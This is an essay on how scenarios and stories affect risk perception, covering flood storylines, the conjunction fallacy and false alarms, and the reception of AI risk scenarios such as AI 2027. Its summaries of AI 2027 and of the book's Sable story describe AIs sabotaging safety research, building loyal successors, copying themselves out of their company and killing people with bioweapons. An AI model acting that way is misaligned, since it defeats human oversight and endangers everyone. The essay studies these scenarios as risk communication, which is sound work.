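The closest experiment compared flood videos with flood maps. For *Virtual Flood Experience Enhances Preparedness Through Emotional and Neural Engagement* (2026), Fujimi, Kochiyama and colleagues recruited 1,000 residents of Osaka, a flood-prone Japanese city. About a quarter watched nine 16-second computer-generated videos showing their city under water from street level. Another quarter looked at nine official flood maps, and the rest saw videos or maps without a flood.

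The flood videos frightened people much more than the flood maps did, with average fear ratings of 3.09 and 2.22 on a four-point scale. Intentions to prepare, on a six-point scale, rose by 0.45 after the videos and 0.27 after the maps. But the researchers found no significant difference in how worried people were, or in how likely or damaging they thought a flood at their own home would be. The researchers measured everything in one sitting, so they couldn't tell whether the effects lasted.

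Other studies measured feelings or trust, which are further from awareness. Shanahan, Reinhold and colleagues (2019), in *Characters matter*, gave 90 people in three Montana towns a dial to record their feelings while they listened to messages about floods. Their feelings varied more during stories than during plain scientific messages, and were positive when the story had a hero. The dial readings can't show whether people remembered the messages. In preliminary results from Bazzurri and Kapaj (2026), a narrative did not significantly change people's trust in maps of the future climate, but information about the maps' uncertainty increased it.

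Craig, Taylor and colleagues (2025) note in *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* that climate services use innovative ways of describing uncertain futures but seldom test them systematically. No one seems to have run the most useful experiment, in which researchers would give some people a storyline about a danger and others a probability for the same danger, then ask everyone weeks later, without a prompt, what dangers come to mind.

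### Why detail makes a story convincing

Scientists may not assign a probability to a storyline, but readers can form their own estimate, and detail tends to raise it. This is called the conjunction fallacy, and YouGov used it to explain the odd answers in its 2023 poll about extinction. Tversky and Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in 1983, using forecasts they had collected the year before.

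They asked 245 Canadian students and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, to estimate how likely certain events were to happen in 1983. Half of each group judged an outcome alone, and the other half judged it together with a possible cause. The averages are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high answers.

| Outcome | Who answered | Outcome alone | Cause added | Outcome with cause |
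|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | A Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended that year. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, even though the second scenario can't be more probable, because it is only one of the ways relations could be suspended. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people naturally judge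 how readily the cause would lead to the effect, and that this raises their estimate of the chance that both will happen. An analyst can therefore make a scenario more persuasive by adding plausible causes, even though adding them can't make it more probable.

No individual forecaster was inconsistent, however, because each saw only one version. Someone who had not thought of Poland could learn from the longer question how relations might plausibly break down. Perhaps the people who saw the short version estimated too low because they failed to imagine how it could happen. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is further from the truth.

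### One path and many

The probability of a whole scenario is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

P(whole scenario) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

If a scenario has ten steps and each is 80% likely given those before it, the probability of the whole scenario is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If each step is 90% likely, the probability is still only about 35%. A reader who finds each step likely may wrongly conclude that the whole story will probably happen.

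In *Burdensome Details*, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends asking where each detail came from. If a futurist's story involves China and then an arms race, how does the futurist know it will be China? A futurist who has no particular reason to name China can make the forecast more probable by leaving the country out.

An outcome can be likely even if every path to it is unlikely. Suppose there are twenty mutually exclusive ways for a disaster to happen, each with a 2% chance. Together they give a 40% chance of disaster, and a critic who rules out one of them lowers the total only to 38%. (If the paths were independent instead, the chance of at least one happening would be about 33%.) This argument works only if each path does have a 2% chance, which is much harder to show than it is to invent twenty paths.

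Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also make an outcome seem too improbable. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, and pointed out that a 50% chance at each would give him about a 2% chance overall. Trump won. One surprise doesn't prove a forecast wrong, but the calculation had a weakness, because a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chances at later stages should be higher than they looked at the start. Multiplying the steps in a long argument for a catastrophe can likewise make the catastrophe seem too improbable, if the developments that make the early steps possible also make the later ones more likely.

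### Imagining too many futures, or too few

An obvious remedy for fixating on one story is to imagine several. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this on experts, as he reports in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked them how probable different futures were for countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded, and had them imagine in detail how each future could come about. Only one of the futures could happen, so the probabilities should have summed to one.

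After the exercise, the experts' probabilities summed to more than one because they had raised their estimates for the futures they imagined without lowering the others enough to compensate. The effect was strongest among the flexible, self-critical thinkers who were usually the better forecasters, probably because they could see how almost any of the stories might come true. In a summary of the book, CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, lists this confusion as the danger of open-mindedness.

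Part of the explanation is that people judge a possibility more likely when someone splits it into specific cases. In 1994 Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler asked Stanford students about the causes of a randomly chosen American death. On average, the students gave natural causes a 58% chance. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates summed to 73%, closer to the true figure of about 92%. Splitting unnatural causes also raised the total, from 32% to 53%, but this took it further from the true figure of about 8%.

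Which futures people choose to imagine also matters. In a 2002 paper on human extinction, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that films rarely show humanity dying out suddenly, with no warning and no heroes, because that would be dull to watch. They often show people defeating monsters or robots. Someone who relies on films to judge which futures are realistic will therefore overestimate how likely the catastrophes that make a good plot are, an error Bostrom called good-story bias. He offered it as a reason for suspicion and did not test it, but it fits the model by Bordalo and colleagues, in which people use whatever they have seen to imagine what they have not. The bias can also make people complacent, since humans usually win in these films.

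In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky objected to people citing *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* in discussions of AI as if the events had happened, which he called generalising from fictional evidence. A screenwriter chooses what the machines want and how the war ends, so a film isn't evidence about either. Saying "it won't be like *The Terminator*" doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because the film still determines which possibility people discuss. A scenario by experts can contain evidence that a film lacks, such as data on how fast a technology is improving. Readers should judge the scenario by that evidence, which would be just as good without the characters and dialogue.

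People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss whatever is hard to imagine. In the foreword to a 1962 book on the attack on Pearl Harbor, the economist Thomas Schelling warned that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. The students who struggled to picture an inflamed liver, and so thought the disease less likely, seem to have made the same error.

A 1978 experiment shows how easily people overlook possibilities that no one has described to them. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, such as a flat battery, and asked how often each was the cause. People put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". The researchers then showed a different group the diagram with several of the main reasons removed. That group should have put about 47% under "other", but put only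 14% there. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for most of what was missing.

A single scenario could therefore lead readers to overestimate how likely the path it describes is and underestimate how likely the paths it leaves out are. Whether they end up too worried or not worried enough about the outcome depends on which error is larger, and that will differ from one danger to another.

### False alarms

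A scenario that doesn't come true might also make people ignore the next warning. Most of the relevant research is about weather. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado appears in the area and period of the warning.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed more people in places where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. When that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher. However, the places may also have differed in ways the economists could not measure.

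Surveys have found that false alarms are less of a problem. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed over 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and found that the false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter. People didn't know the rate, and thought warnings were more accurate than they were. In 1996, Hurricanes Bertha and Fran each threatened South Carolina but hit North Carolina. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the false alarm over Bertha had little effect on whether South Carolinians evacuated for Fran.

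An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn suggests that giving people probabilities can limit the damage from false alarms. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer program. They followed the advice less when it had produced more false alarms, but a small reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling them the probability of freezing was more effective at getting them to follow the advice and make good decisions. If a forecaster says there is a 30% chance of ice and none forms, people have less reason to feel misled than if the forecaster had simply predicted ice.

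It is hard to know how far this applies to rare catastrophes. A tornado warning lasts less than an hour, and people in a stormy region hear many. A warning about a pandemic or AI may last for decades, and people can't check it against a record of similar warnings. If a decade passes without a disaster, they can't tell whether the danger was never real, precautions prevented the disaster, or they were lucky.

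*The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, included three scenarios of famine and war, and Ehrlich said that none of them would come true as written. But he also began the book by stating flatly that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and famine on that scale did not happen. Critics have treated the scenarios as failed predictions ever since. In 2009 Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, called the scenarios perhaps the book's biggest tactical error. *AI 2027*, a scenario with a year in its title and dates that have since been revised, could face the same complaint.

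### How to limit the distortion

Authors can make it clearer that a scenario is only one possibility by publishing several, including some in which the disaster doesn't happen. The Swiss civil protection office, for example, writes three storylines of increasing severity for each hazard. Tetlock's results show that publishing several isn't enough if the scenarios are supposed to inform probabilities, because someone also has to check that the probabilities add up to 100%. If a person assigns probabilities of 50%, 40% and 60% to three mutually exclusive futures that cover every possibility, the total is 150%, and dividing each figure by 1.5 gives 33%, 27% and 40%.

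Such corrections can help a great deal. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that splitting up possibilities also affected intelligence analysts' judgments. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to be consistent and then averaged across analysts, the average error fell by 61%. People can also learn to check their probabilities as they go. In a forecasting tournament in the early 2010s, Tetlock and his colleagues taught some volunteers to imagine new futures without giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that summed to more than one.

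Authors who state a probability should give one for the outcome by any route and another for the particular story. For example, they might put the chance of an engineered pandemic by 2050 at 10%, but the chance of one happening much as they describe at less than 0.1%. Readers who see only the first figure may apply it to the story, while those who see only the second may conclude that there is little to worry about.

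For his thesis, *Communicating risk in intelligence forecasts*, Nathan Dieckmann gave people forecasts that contained a stated likelihood and a narrative summary of the evidence. The narrative affected how likely people thought the event was more than the number did. People who were good with numbers relied more on the stated likelihood, while those who were less good with them relied more on the narrative. Adding a probability to a scenario may therefore do less to correct the impression it leaves on people who are less good with numbers.

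The way authors present the number makes a difference. In another of their experiments, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% gave the second group a higher figure, which is impossible. When students were asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the mistake. When they also had to say how many of the 100 were over 55, only 11% did. So instead of giving a path a 2% chance, authors could ask readers to picture 100 possible futures and tell them that the disaster happens in 40, including two in which it happens in this particular way.

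Describing probabilities in words alone is more likely to mislead people. In eight experiments with 4,150 people, reported in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich and colleagues (2025) found that people thought scientists agreed less when a forecast called an outcome "unlikely" than when it gave the outcome "a small probability", although both phrases can describe the same chance. Craig and colleagues conclude from earlier reviews that combining words and numbers may work best.

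Storylines were meant for cases where no one has a defensible estimate of an event's probability. Authors can instead describe what to expect if the event happens and leave its probability open. Sillmann and colleagues give the example of La Niña, a recurring pattern of cooler water in the Pacific that contributed to a severe drought in Texas in 2011. Scientists are unsure whether climate change will make La Niña more common, but they know much more about what the resulting drought would do to Texas.

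Clearly separating forecast from illustration also helps, but a disclaimer on the first page probably won't be enough. Musolff and colleagues' stories affected participants' estimates even when participants knew in advance that the stories were about a different company. Marking the difference throughout would be more useful. Writers could say which steps they would defend as forecasts and which details, such as the name of a country or a month, they chose only to make the story readable.

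Some choices are harder to mark because they affect the whole plot. In *A social science typology of climate change storylines*, Maybom and Boyd (2026) argue that scientists treat storylines as neutral when they are not. Boyd was also an author of the 2018 paper that made the case for storylines. The same flood can appear as a hazard for engineers to manage, a test of a community's resilience, an emergency, or the result of inequality. Each version can be accurate, but each suggests a different answer about who should act. Describing the flood in two of these ways would at least show readers that the author had a choice.

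## Which scenarios have been used to warn about AI, and whom did they reach?

Some people who write about AI catastrophes describe a danger they hope to prevent, without saying how likely it is. Others ask readers to take the plot seriously as a forecast, and they give dates for its events.

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, produced the short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It was shown to diplomats in Geneva who were discussing autonomous weapons, and millions of people watched it online. In the film, which makes no forecast, a businessman demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the forehead. Swarms of the drones later kill politicians and students. Russell then appears as himself and tells viewers that the technologies already exist. The defence analyst Paul Scharre objected that the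 film left out defences against such drones, and Russell and his colleagues published a reply. No treaty banning such weapons followed, but some powerful governments opposed a ban anyway, so the lack of a treaty is weak evidence about the film's influence.

Researchers first wrote AI scenarios more to test their own thinking than to warn others. In 2021 AI Impacts, a small research group, started collecting "vignettes", short histories of an imagined future. Each author wrote one, let others point out what was implausible, and revised it. For a workshop on these vignettes, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year scenario starting in 2022.

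Kokotajlo's vignette held up well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists its mistakes. Kokotajlo expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't come. Still, he was writing over a year before ChatGPT, and Alexander thought that a reader who missed the date could mistake the post for a slightly garbled history. Alexander wasn't neutral, since he was helping to write the sequel. People remember this vignette because it did well, so its accuracy doesn't show how reliable vignettes are in general.

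OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022. When he left in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. That made his warning stronger evidence, like an engineer's criticism of her own employer. He then founded a non-profit, the AI Futures Project, to write the sequel.

### AI 2027

The sequel, *AI 2027*, came out on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) presented it as their best guess about how superhuman AI might arrive. The other authors were Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had run an AI policy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student specialising in computer chips.

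In the story, AI systems get better at programming throughout 2025 and 2026 and start to speed up AI research. In early 2027 the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, has almost fully automated its coding, and China steals its best model. The AIs improve their successors faster and faster, and by the end of the year they far surpass people at every mental task and have developed goals of their own. Staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, someone leaks a memo to *The New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

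The story has two endings, depending on the committee's vote. If it votes to race on, the AIs design successors loyal to themselves, spend two years building robots and factories, and kill almost everyone with a bioweapon in 2030. If it votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, which works, although nobody had time to be sure it would. People survive, but Alexander expected a few dozen company bosses and officials to hold most of the power.

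### How and why they wrote it

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024. The team worked forward one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. Extrapolated trends, war games and comments from experts influenced different parts of the story.

Extrapolation mattered most for computing power, which Dean forecast early on. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said that the forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came later. The team changed little in the plot because moving it by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. The later forecasts mostly explain the team's reasoning and were not the source of the plot.

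The war games were more useful for the politics. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out events from April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman AI programmer and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence, and a few end with a world war. Both endings come after April 2027, which the team chose as the starting point because it considers that the last point at which its story is "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

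Hundreds of people commented on drafts, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who later became one of the scenario's best-known critics. Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier.

Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote a story instead of listing the risks partly because people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what one would look like. A specific story lets readers say which step they reject. He also thought that a story would feel more real than an abstract argument and that more people would finish it. The team offered $2,500 for each good alternative scenario, but Lifland was disappointed by how few people built on the work.

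The authors wrote a second ending to show what success might look like, and because they worried that readers would find a single ending overconfident. They also tried to write a slowdown long enough to make the AIs reliably safe, but they couldn't find a politically believable way for it to happen, and the hopeful ending they published depends on people getting lucky.

### Who read it and who watched it

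Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks, and 166,000 watched an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, according to the AI Futures Project's follow-up post, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Lifland said the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

The best-known reader of *AI 2027* was the US vice president, JD Vance. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by one of Douthat's earlier guests (Kokotajlo). Vance never gave the title, so accounts differ. tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian article based partly on *The Washington Post*, says that he acknowledged reading it and was seriously worried. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian article based on *The Guardian*,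 says only that he seemed to refer to it.

In China, bloggers and news sites covered the scenario within a day or so, and the website remained accessible there. The largest known audience was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a discussion drew about 155,000 views. One article, which ran on the mainstream news sites Sina Finance and The Paper, left everything about China out of its timeline, so its readers learned about a machine takeover but not about the arms race that leads to it. One of the most faithful summaries, by a blogger who labelled it science fiction, had 24 views two weeks later.

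Far more people saw the story on video. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, made a YouTube film about *AI 2027* that runs a little over half an hour. It later published the results for that film and its next one, which was about offensive posts by the chatbot Grok.

| | *AI 2027* film | Grok film |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
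| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first film. It credits much of the film's success to the story format and to the subject, since a BBC video about *AI 2027* also did unusually well. Viewers watched an average of 29% of the film, or nine to ten minutes, so many of them probably missed the ending.

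An hour of viewing costs 11 cents, and 80,000 Hours guesses that it is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. The equivalent of one reading hour would therefore cost between $0.33 and $33. The organisation says it has no good data on who is watching or whether the films change what people do.

### What the audience figures leave out

A view count measures how often people started a video but not what they already believed, and people who choose a film about AI destroying humanity may already be worried about it. 80,000 Hours also advertised the film to 500,000 newsletter subscribers. Some viewers were unconvinced, and commenters called the film speculative or alarmist.

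National polls wouldn't reveal the effect either. Suppose each of the 8.9 million views came from a different American adult, or about 3% of all adults, and the film persuaded an extra 10% of them that AI would probably cause extinction. The national figure would rise by 0.3 percentage points, far less than the margin of error in a poll of 3,000 people.

We also can't tell what Vance believed before he read the scenario. When Douthat later asked him whether the US could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

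AI 2027 predicted little public concern about AI. In its scenario, only 4% of Americans tell Gallup in 2027 that AI is the country's most important problem, even though AIs can already hack on their own. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained argued that such AIs would cause more public anger than that. The authors replied that the most frightening abilities would stay secret, and that issues rarely score high on Gallup's question, with climate change at only 1% that spring. So far the authors seem closer to right, since the Gallup category that includes AI was at 1% in September 2026.

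### "A work of fiction"

When the scenario came out, Marcus called it fiction, not science, and said he wished people would take it less seriously. He accepted that it could come true but thought this very unlikely. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus repeats the criticism and adds that such stories are practically marketing for AI companies, which raise money by persuading investors that superhuman AI is close.

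He is right that the scenario is improbable, and Lifland and his co-authors agree. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that they tried to choose the likeliest option for the main developments, then had to fill in details that were each improbable. He put the chance that AIs would adopt the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. He also thinks it less than 50% likely that AIs with the wrong goals would kill everyone, and many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Readers will probably remember the bioweapon best, though the team wasn't confident of the extinction it causes. Readers who don't separate the main developments from the added details can fall for the conjunction fallacy and think the whole story more likely because it is detailed.

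Choosing the most likely option at each point also makes the story go too fast. One reader wrote an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay AI into the next decade. The authors answered that they had left out all three because each was less likely than not. But if each has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Alexander suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he expected slower progress.

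The more damaging criticism concerned the calculations behind the story. One of the models extrapolated the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The authors thought each doubling might take less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time, then infinitely many doublings take

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

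In the model, AI can do tasks of unlimited length after 50 months, whether it starts with tasks that take a minute or an hour. A reader, Peter Johnson, complained that even "a sloth with an abacus" would become superhuman AI within a few years under this model.

The authors admitted that they had built this part quickly and should have made its influence clearer. But they said the trend was never meant to apply to sloths, and that they had relied more on a second model, which depended less on the trend. Lifland later corrected the calculations after further criticism from Johnson and a blogger called titotal. The corrections were one reason he pushed back his own forecast by two years that July. The authors paid titotal a $500 bounty but maintained that superhuman programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility. Critics could find these errors because the authors had published their reasoning,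 which few storytellers do.

### When the dates moved

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected human-level AI around 2030. Marcus announced that doomsday was officially postponed. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry and felt misled. The Romanian article that relayed *The Guardian*'s story was titled, in translation, "The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon".

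The authors replied in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that they had never been confident of 2027 and that several newspapers had compared two different kinds of figure. For most of the authors, 2027 was at or near the mode, the single most likely year. The new dates were medians, the dates by which an event has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 12% and 2030 10%, and spreads the rest over later years. Their mode is 2027, but their median is 2030, and they think there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen in 2027.

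The same post lists the authors' past medians for AI that outperforms top experts at practically all mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

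Kokotajlo pushed his median back by two to three years after publication, and Lifland pushed his back by about four. These changes were real but smaller than the headlines implied, and Lifland had once made a much larger change toward an earlier date.

The misunderstanding was still partly the authors' fault. Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved to 2028 before publication, and Alexander explained in his launch post that they kept 2027 because it was still the most likely year and would be annoying to change. A hurried policymaker would see the title and might well miss the explanation. Lifland concedes that the name made people focus on the date more than the team expected. The authors added a clarifying note to the website in November 2025, after millions of people had heard the story.

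Krishnan's reaction resembles a response to a false alarm, though it came more than a year before the date in the title. The forecasts then moved again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had come forward by a similar amount. This was partly because new models were completing longer tasks than expected. But Kokotajlo had also lowered his threshold, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. If task length doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

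In February 2026, the authors first graded their *AI 2027* predictions for 2025. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had moved slightly earlier again. They also gave a newer grade, saying that events seemed to be moving 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted.

In the story, superintelligence arrives 32 months after publication. At 70% to 90% of that speed, it would take 36 to 46 months and arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. The authors don't make this calculation, and it is probably too simple, because the grade covers the years in which people still do most AI research, while everything alarming in the story happens after AIs take over that research. The authors also graded their own work. Their latest forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, so a deliberate pause would delay the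 real dates without proving the forecasts wrong.

Two bets with outsiders will test the forecasts in *AI 2027*. The entrepreneur Diego Basch bet $100 that there will be no superhuman AI programmers by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, bet $800 against the authors' $100 that by April 2028 *AI 2027* will have proved less accurate than "What 2026 Looks Like".

### Stories without a date

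Authors can warn about AI without forecasting how events will unfold. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. Most of it is argument, but the middle section tells the story of Sable, an AI that copies itself out of the company that made it, acquires money and human helpers, and releases a deadly virus. Yudkowsky had long warned that adding details to a prediction makes it less likely to come true, and he and Soares tell readers that the real events would be different. They compare facing such an AI to playing chess against a much stronger opponent, where you can predict that you will lose without predicting the moves.

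No one can fault the story for getting a date wrong, but readers also can't check it against events as they can with *AI 2027*, so their confidence in it has to depend on the argument that accompanies it.

*The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, presents five scenarios for European policymakers. They differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems. Each scenario has two possible endings. In the first, AI progress stalls for lack of data and investment, and the scenario ends either with cheap, useful tools for everyone or with hackers exploiting a powerful open model. Each scenario starts with its assumptions, so officials can see what would have to be true for it to happen.

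CFG chose the scenarios partly because they were varied and thought-provoking. It meant officials to test policies against all of them, so a policy that works only if AI stalls would fail. This is closer to how flood planners use storylines than to a forecast, and a set of ten endings is less likely to spread than a single frightening one. The British government took a similar approach in June 2026, when it published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) to help policymakers plan. By then it expected AI's capabilities to keep increasing even if progress slowed significantly.

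Two films shown in cinemas in early 2026 were aimed at a general audience. In the comedy *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, a man from the future recruits the customers of a Los Angeles diner to stop a rogue AI. Bostrom warned that this sort of plot would make catastrophe look like something heroes prevent. In the documentary *The AI Doc*, an expectant father asks researchers and company leaders whether AI will leave his child a future.

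### A reason to race?

Some readers took *AI 2027* as an argument for beating China. In the scenario, China steals the American model, and the outcome depends on how the Americans use a lead of a few months. Zhihu users complained of anti-China bias, and commenters on the 80,000 Hours film also disliked the framing. Other critics thought the spy-thriller scenes overshadowed the message about safety. Marcus wrote that many of the scenario's talking points had caught on in Washington.

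The authors deny recommending anything. According to a footnote in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, an exchange between a critic of the scenario and a defender, they hope "that what we depict does not come to pass". The story would also be a strange choice as propaganda for racing, because the decision to race kills nearly everyone.

But the objection has some merit. In the good ending, America slows down for only a few months and still stays ahead, so a reader could conclude that the country needs the biggest possible lead before it can be careful. Vance's worry that China wouldn't pause also drives the characters in the story. The team found no believable way to write a longer slowdown, and readers may have come to think that a longer one isn't realistic.

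In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030. This time the group says outright that it is recommending a course of action, not predicting one. It also wants companies to give the public access to the advanced models they use internally. Semafor reported that people who favour faster AI development had already criticised the idea.

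The new title also caused some confusion. In *The Good News*, Twyman describes the "existential dread" he felt after reading *AI 2027* and his relief when its authors moved their dates later. He then mistook the 2040 in the new title for their latest forecast and concluded that the great changes were 13 years further off than he had thought. He is only one reader, but an unusually attentive one who had written about the first scenario several times.

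According to tportal, Kokotajlo told *The Washington Post* that a US president will one day panic about AI, and that he hopes people will already be discussing ideas like his plan in *AI 2040* by then.

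## What do experiments show about AI risk stories?

No one knows how many people changed their minds because of *AI 2027*, but several groups of researchers have tested how people respond to short stories, headlines, articles and arguments about AI. They either ran randomised experiments or questioned the same people before and after. Most collected their data before 2025, so the same warnings might have a different effect now.

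### One victim or many

Tabi Ward led the most direct test of stories for her honours thesis. She and her colleagues describe it in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. The 1,794 participants, from the US, the UK and Australia, each read one short story about a danger from AI, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or an AI-designed chemical weapon. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe the size of the problem. The researchers drafted the stories with a June 2023 version of ChatGPT, then edited them to keep features such as length and tone consistent.

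Concern rose after every story, but slightly more after those about a single victim than after versions that gave statistics. The difference was 0.06 points on the scale of concern (p = 0.016). If answers had a standard deviation of about one point, the average reader of a victim's story was more concerned than only about 52% of those who read the statistics.

Readers also found the victims' stories more vivid. Ward and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some other factor, and found that vividness accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06 effect. How controllable the danger seemed accounted for almost none of it. But the researchers didn't assign vividness at random, so people may have called a story vivid because it had worried them.

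The most compelling story, about one victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports. This suggests that an invented victim can be as effective as a real one, which matters for a catastrophe that has no victims yet. But a nerve agent is more frightening than a biased camera, and either difference could explain the result.

Ward and colleagues recommend examples that are easy to imagine. Some writers explain the danger of AI by asking what could go wrong if someone told it to copy a strawberry cell by cell. The researchers think it might work better to say that AIs could earn money, rent more computers and grow into a population of billions. They didn't test either example, and neither has an individual victim, so we can't tell from their results which would work better.

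### Science fiction and "killer robots"

Many people get their ideas about dangerous AI from films. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied this in a survey experiment published in 2018, which they summarise in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots", as campaigners for a ban do, affected people's answers. They also asked which popular science fiction films and series people had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions about weapons, and half afterwards.

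Neither the label nor the reminder of science fiction had a significant effect on the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Being asked about science fiction first strengthened this opposition, but only among the most devoted fans. A question about robot films can only remind people of films they have seen, much as the reminders in the cyberattack experiment by Bordalo and colleagues worked by bringing people's own experiences to mind.

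Fans of science fiction films may distrust military robots for other reasons, so the link between watching the films and opposing these weapons is weaker evidence that the films influence opinion.

Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans oppose autonomous weapons because of real concerns rather than campaigners' language. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. But someone who grew up with *The Terminator* may not know where their unease comes from, and showing people "killer robots" once in a survey is a poor test of the phrase's effect when they have heard it for years.

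### Stories about the reader's own life

A newer approach is to make the reader the main character. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people spent about six minutes writing a story about their own future, while an AI system suggested details. In one experiment's scenario, written by 1,007 people, the writer had to wait 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to medical training. In the other, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the writer's daily life. Neither scenario was about the dangers of AI. Both experiments compared the personal story with an expert-written story and with writing about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

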